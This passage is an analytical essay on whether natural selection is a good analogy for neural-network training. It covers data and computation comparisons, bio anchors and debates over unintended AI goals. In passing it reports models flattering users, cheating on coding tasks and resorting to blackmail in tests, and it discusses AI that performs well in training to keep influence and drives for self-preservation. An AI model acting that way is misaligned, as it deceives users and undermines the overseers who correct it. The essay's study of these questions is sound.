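The comparison holds only until the conversation ends. A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday usually still knows it on Tuesday, but a model starts its next conversation with the same weights, so it can use the name only if someone has saved it and put it in the prompt. Prompt length is also limited. Some models accept a million tokens, which is about 25 days' worth of words for the person in the earlier example.

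Byrnes saw this gap between training and use as a reason to doubt Buckman's kind of mapping. People keep learning as they work, so what they figure out in the first five minutes of a problem changes how they think in the next five. If a model's weights stay fixed during use, gradient descent has to build an understanding of the world and also produce a second algorithm, inside the model, that can extend that understanding. Byrnes called this solving the problem twice. He also pointed out that the two aims may conflict, because a model that already knows what is in a biology textbook has less to gain from learning to read one.

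Training has achieved both to a considerable extent, since current models know a great deal and learn well from long prompts. But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that most jobs need skills specific to the company and the situation, and that AI still has no robust, efficient way to acquire them. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel responds that human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up a training run for each such task.

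### How much of the mind is in the genes?

Byrnes's mapping depends on people learning most of what they know during their lives. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, initially produces signals that are useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning. On his account, genes still provide the learning rules and the large-scale wiring, and the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth, so the brain is not a blank slate.

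Part of his evidence is that areas of the cortex with similar circuitry do very different jobs, such as vision and planning, as you would expect if one general method learned from different inputs. He also points to the cerebellum, where about 50 billion small neurons seem to combine nearby signals at random. If so, genes can't specify in advance what each combination will mean, so the circuits that receive the combinations have to learn it.

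The psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give genes a much larger role. On their view, natural selection built specialised mental mechanisms for particular problems, so a baby's brain is more like a pretrained network than a random one. Similarly, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that people learn language with circuits that are "primed and ready" for it. If this is right, evolution did some of the learning that a language model has to do from text, which would support Buckman and explain part of the data gap.

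Byrnes replies that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. An adult cortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing even one bit for each would take over 16,000 times as much space as the genome has, so the genome can't list them individually. But a short rule can specify a very large, regular structure, and Byrnes accepted a correction along these lines. Spiders spin webs without being taught, so a small genome can produce elaborate behaviour.

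Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests a compromise: evolution built many specific cost functions that train different parts of the cortex. These play the same role as a loss, so evolution would resemble a developer deciding what a network should learn. This seems the most plausible of these views because it explains how a small genome could strongly influence what people learn. But neuroscientists haven't settled how much the genes specify.

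### How learning can speed up evolution

Frank's example of the 20-bit string, in which learning during life helps a population find the one good genotype, simplifies a simulation from Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). The simulation's target is a pattern of 20 possible connections in a neural network. Each connection has its own gene, which makes the connection present, absent or undecided. An organism tries random settings for the undecided connections until it finds the right pattern or runs out of tries.

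Hinton and Nowlan gave each organism 1,000 tries. If all the connections that its genes have decided are correct, its chance of success depends on how many are left:

| Undecided connections | Chance of finding the pattern |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | Almost 100% |

Evolution never solved the problem without learning, but with learning it succeeded after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Selection hardly affected the last few undecided genes, because organisms could learn those connections in a few tries.

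Hinton and Nowlan conclude that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources. But they chose an extreme problem, and evolution doesn't need this help if fitness already rises steadily towards the best genes.

Inheriting learned changes would be hard in practice, because the organism would have to work out which genetic changes would lead development to reproduce the connections it had learned. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it changes the same weights that the finished model uses.

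In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used gradient descent for lifetime learning. They trained each network briefly, scored it, and let the best networks reproduce. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with random noise added.

One task was to link plants and animals to their attributes. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at it before training than at the start, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved. In another task, evolved networks kept a pole balanced for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones, though the movements they selected were more like those of successful networks.

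So selection can produce a network that can't yet do a task but learns it quickly, whereas pretraining produces a model that already has many skills. The journal eLife called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. The networks also evolved on the same plants-and-animals task that they later learned, so the result doesn't show that they would learn a new task faster. Part of the speed-up might simply come from noise making the weights larger over the generations. The two-weight network, for example, learns very slowly when both weights are close to zero. Training a population for 4,000 generations also takes far more computation than it saves if only one trained network is needed.

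### Why human progress suddenly sped up

Human technology has changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, although human anatomy has changed little. Some writers expect a similar jump in AI, which they call a "sharp left turn", when a trained model starts to learn much faster than gradient descent can teach it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks:

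1. Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation.
2. During that generation, every brain keeps learning. At two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates.
3. In other animals, death wipes out what each individual has learned, and the next generation starts again.
4. Human culture preserves some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, and each brain update is worth no more than one generation of selection, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.
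5. Gradient descent keeps its updates in the weights, and developers put most of their computation into one large model instead of millions of short-lived learners.
6. AI training therefore has no comparable reserve of wasted learning that a small change could release.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch. But if each model takes ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together took only a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing their training would give a modest gain, far less than a factor of 100,000.

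Critics dispute the third premise, because many animals also learn by imitating or being taught by others. They argue that if passing on more learning had been an easy way to gain a huge advantage, it would probably have evolved much earlier. The human jump may instead have begun when culture became able to sustain itself and improve. Nobody knows exactly what happened, so it's hard to rule out a similar jump in AI.

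Buckman's mapping suggests a problem with the fifth premise. If learning within a prompt corresponds to learning within a lifetime, then AI systems do discard most of what they learn when each conversation ends. Reliably keeping it might have an effect like that of culture. The gain could be much smaller than it was for humans, though, because models already start with a lot of human knowledge, and developers can save notes or train new models on old conversations.

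Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he doesn't think this rules out a jump in capabilities. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they pick the good ones and keep building on them. An AI that could do all of this, in any field, might go far beyond existing human knowledge. Byrnes thought the public models of the time could do it only to a small extent. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but software can check a proof, so these results are weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields where no such check can replace good judgement.

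Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress shouldn't use evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope's conclusion seems too strong, but his argument removes one reason to expect a jump. He also accepts that AI could improve quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research or gathering its own training data. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and evidence from that work is a better guide to the speed of progress than human prehistory.

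### Forecasting from a lifetime or from all of evolution

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world. Two of her reference points, or anchors, correspond to the two mappings.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while growing up. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, also by Byrnes, explains that 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10²⁷, assuming that computers would learn less efficiently than brains. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems throughout evolutionary history. Cotra's central estimate was about 10⁴¹ operations, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵.

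Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. One reason was that companies could already afford close to that much computation. The AlphaStar system had used about 10²³ operations in 2019, so if the anchor were right, someone should probably have built transformative AI already, or been close to it. Byrnes replied that nobody can run a learning algorithm before it has been invented. He also thought that the factor of 1,000 double-counted the inefficiency of computers, because 10¹⁵ was already an estimate of what a computer would need to match a brain.

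Cotra's overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main mistake was in the growth rate and had little to do with the anchors. Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, about 3.6-fold from computing power and 3-fold from algorithms. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives about 2030.

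The same rates give a rough idea of how current training compares with the anchors. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and six years of 3.6-fold annual growth brings that to about 2 × 10²⁶. This is 200 times the computation of a human lifetime and a fifth of Cotra's adjusted figure. After accounting for better algorithms, it is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, which is well past the lifetime anchor but around a trillion times less than evolution's 10⁴¹. Models at this level already do software tasks that take skilled people a day, so AI this capable clearly didn't need anything like evolution's total.

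This favours Byrnes's mapping as a guide to computation, even though it was a poor guide to data. Current models use far more words than a person but do much less computation per word. On the figures above, a brain does about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word a person encounters, around 400 times as many as a model that uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 27 trillion words.

The evolution anchor would be a poor guide even if Buckman is right that pretraining plays the role of evolution. Gradient descent could fill that role with far less computation, because backpropagation gets much more information per unit of computation than selection does.

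## Whether the argument from evolution to unintended goals needs blind search

Backpropagation's efficiency makes evolution a poor guide to how much computation training needs. But Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly as evidence of what a trained AI will want. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue roughly as follows:

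1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, yet it produced animals that want other things.
2. This happened because simple drives that worked were easier to arrive at than an understanding of reproduction and a wish for it.
3. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves measured behaviour, and tends to use the mechanisms that are easiest to produce.
4. A trained AI will therefore acquire drives that fit its training but that its developers didn't intend.
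5. As the AI becomes more capable and gains new options, those drives will lead it away from what the developers wanted.

A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, probably without knowing that they will feed it in winter. To store nuts as part of a plan to have young in spring, a squirrel would need concepts such as winter and mating, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had such concepts. The urge is also crude. Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid.

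Yudkowsky and Soares explain human taste in the same way. Genes could easily link the taste of sugar to pleasure, but linking pleasure to a concept of nutrition was much harder. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishment until people learned to make junk food. Their main AI example is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and they think this left some models with something like a basic urge to flatter, which is dangerous when a user is at risk of psychosis.

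### Where guessing comes in

Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers force AIs to "stumble blindly around" until they find structures that produce the right behaviour. Unlike mutation, a gradient step is not blind. The phrase fits reinforcement learning better, since a flattering answer may first appear by chance and then earn a reward. Even then, backpropagation calculates the changes that make flattery more likely.

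The argument doesn't need the word "blindly", though. It needs training to be local, so that new abilities build on whatever drives are already there. It also needs training to lack foresight and to score behaviour, not motives. Gradient descent meets all three conditions. The gradient does depend on how the network produces its answers, but two motives that lead to the same answers get the same loss.

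A small example shows how calculated steps can produce an unintended preference. Suppose a model rates foods using the formula

rating = a × sweetness + b × nutrients

and the right rating is the amount of nutrients. The only food in the training data has 1 unit of nutrients and a sweetness of 3, so any values with 3*a* + *b* = 1 fit perfectly. If both parameters start at zero, the slope for *a* is always three times the slope for *b*, because the sweetness signal is three times as strong. Gradient descent with small steps therefore ends at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The model then gives 0.9 to a sweetener with no nutrients and 0.1 to a nourishing food with no sweetness. It has learned to value mostly sweetness, without a single guess.

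### The argument without evolution

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restates their argument without evolution in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No step in his version depends on how training finds its updates. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance out as success in training, and that current AI systems show signs of such forces. Developers' fixes, he adds, usually leave the causes in place, so a model that behaves well in one language may misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese.

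In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson also treats the two processes alike when he summarizes the book. He takes it to argue that we can infer little about what a mind will want in different circumstances from the fact that natural selection or training on data produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

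In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant who didn't find the evolution analogy useful made the point with a thought experiment. A designer plans the human brain on paper, 100,000 years ago, so that people will have many descendants. She adds pain so that they avoid injury, and a liking for sweet food so that they eat well on the savannah. None of her choices is a blind guess. But people later invent ice cream and video games, and take drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. The story shows that unintended goals can arise without blind search if circumstances change enough, though it isn't evidence about AI.

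### Breeding as a better comparison

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

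Christiano agrees that training can produce unintended motives. He accepts that rewarding an AI doesn't generally make it want reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI could have any of a wide range of motives and still do well in training, because doing well would help it keep its influence.

The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar case using dogs, which adapted to the surroundings people made for them. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. But according to the essay, this might not be enough for a superintelligence, since an extremely intelligent dog might want to replace humans with more loving owners.

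Breeding is still guess-and-check search, because breeders wait for useful variants to appear and choose among them. If it gives better results than natural selection, that is because someone chooses what to select for. The food example works the same way. If developers add the sweetener to the training data with its correct rating of zero, only *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fits both foods. The extra example would correct the model whether it was trained by mutation and selection or by gradient descent.

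Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have published a direct reply to the breeding objection. Another member of MIRI's staff gave a personal reply in a forum discussion, arguing that selection shapes only the traits it tests, so other traits can turn out surprisingly. Tigers are orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and it made no difference that humans can. Breeders gave bulldogs the shape they wanted, but also unwanted breathing problems. An AI can vary in many more ways than a dog, and developers don't know which of those ways their tests miss.

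A critic answered that networks favour simple rules, so the important question is whether the simplest rule that fits the training data is the one developers wanted. This is a better way to frame the problem than counting the ways a system could go wrong, but the answer could still be no. A simple rule such as "please the user" may fit users' ratings better than "help the user" does.

Other critics reject the premise that evolution selected for fitness itself. If a breeder keeps only light-coloured moths, the genes for lightness have the highest fitness, but it would be odd to say the breeder selected for fitness. In the same way, they argue, natural selection favoured particular traits, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and caring for them, and most people still have these traits. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. This fairly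 corrects the claim that humans abandoned what evolution selected for, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a model that learns exactly what training rewarded will flatter people if training rewarded flattery.

### Correcting individual outputs

Some objections depend more directly on gradients. Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, points out that evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream, because ancestral humans had no ice cream. Developers can penalise unwanted outputs as they find them. A breeder can do something similar, but only by rejecting a whole animal, while backpropagation calculates how every weight contributed to a particular output. Corrections are therefore much more efficient and precise, although someone still has to notice or anticipate the problem.

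Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, emphasise that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think this makes the results of training much more predictable, and they compare training to a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

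Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Elsewhere on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they argue that a small genome could not hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, so it was simpler to make people seem honest by making them really care about honesty. They think gradient descent needs such shortcuts less, because it can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, and so is less likely to produce real honesty or friendship.

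The disagreement is about how much detail each process can specify. Evolution strategies also change every weight, using random trials, so the same arguments would apply to them. Detailed control should make a model's behaviour more predictable in situations like those in its training data, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But that control doesn't determine which of several well-fitting rules the model will follow elsewhere. Nor has anyone shown that training with more parameters makes real honesty less likely.

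The order of training may matter more. A language model learns what people mean by helpfulness during pretraining, before developers reward it for being helpful, whereas our ancestors had no concept of nutrition for evolution to attach pleasure to. This weakens the premise that crude drives are easier to produce than the intended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting friendly people doesn't require being friendly, just as predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require being drunk. They are right that understanding a goal isn't the same as having it, but a goal that a model already understands should still be easier to instil than one it can't represent.

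Bensinger accepts that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks they would fail in a race to superintelligence. He argues that tests on a general who is too weak to stage a coup don't reliably show what the general would do once he could succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, which would give people time to find and fix problems. Both arguments would be the same if developers trained AI by random guessing.

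### Does evolution predict anything about training?

A close model of training should help researchers predict how particular training methods behave, and another participant in the 2023 discussion argued that evolution doesn't. For example, it gives no reason to expect a difference between Adam and its variant AdamW. The brain has been a better source of ideas, including for the design of image-recognition networks.

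Defenders of the analogy said that networks can fit their training data too closely, much as species can become too specialised for one habitat, and that learning rates and mutation rates both seem to work best at some middle value. The critic replied that it is easy to find parallels after the fact, and that developers usually lower the learning rate during training, while evolution doesn't seem to lower mutation rates in the same way. A defender then suggested that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so someone could have predicted that learning rates should fall as models become more complex. Nobody in the exchange gave an example of a prediction made in advance.

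Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered this critic, but they partly agree. They warn against generic biological analogies because gradient descent is so different from natural selection, and they recommend only narrow ones. Their claim about goals is fairly narrow. It needs only one example in which selection for a result produced creatures that don't want that result, and evolution can be that example without predicting anything about the Adam optimizer. But one example shows only that this can happen. It can't support their much stronger claim that AI systems trained with anything like current methods would almost certainly end up with disastrous goals.

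Barnett and colleagues go further and call the theory unfalsifiable, because when a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that training taught it to seem friendly. They argue that by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence of strange drives, including models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too, so the examples don't show that AI is alien. They are right, but developers didn't want this behaviour, so it is still evidence that training can produce tendencies nobody intended.

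### What a different search method would change

The method of search could still affect which unintended goals a model acquires. In the original food example, gradient descent starting from zero always ends with the same preference for sweetness, while separate runs of random mutation and selection would drift to different preferences. Something similar could happen in language models, but the experiments that compared evolution strategies with GRPO measured the models' skills and did not test their goals.

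A different argument from evolution does need real selection. *The Selfish Machine?* discusses Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. This requires competition in which some systems spread more than others. Such competition could happen even if gradient descent trained all of them.

The dispute over goals therefore depends little on how training finds its steps. Neither critics who show that gradient descent calculates its updates nor defenders who call both processes blind have done enough to settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is right. The answer depends much more on whether the training data separates the intended goal from its substitutes, which rule a network learns when several fit the data, and whether corrections still work when an AI has options that nobody could test.
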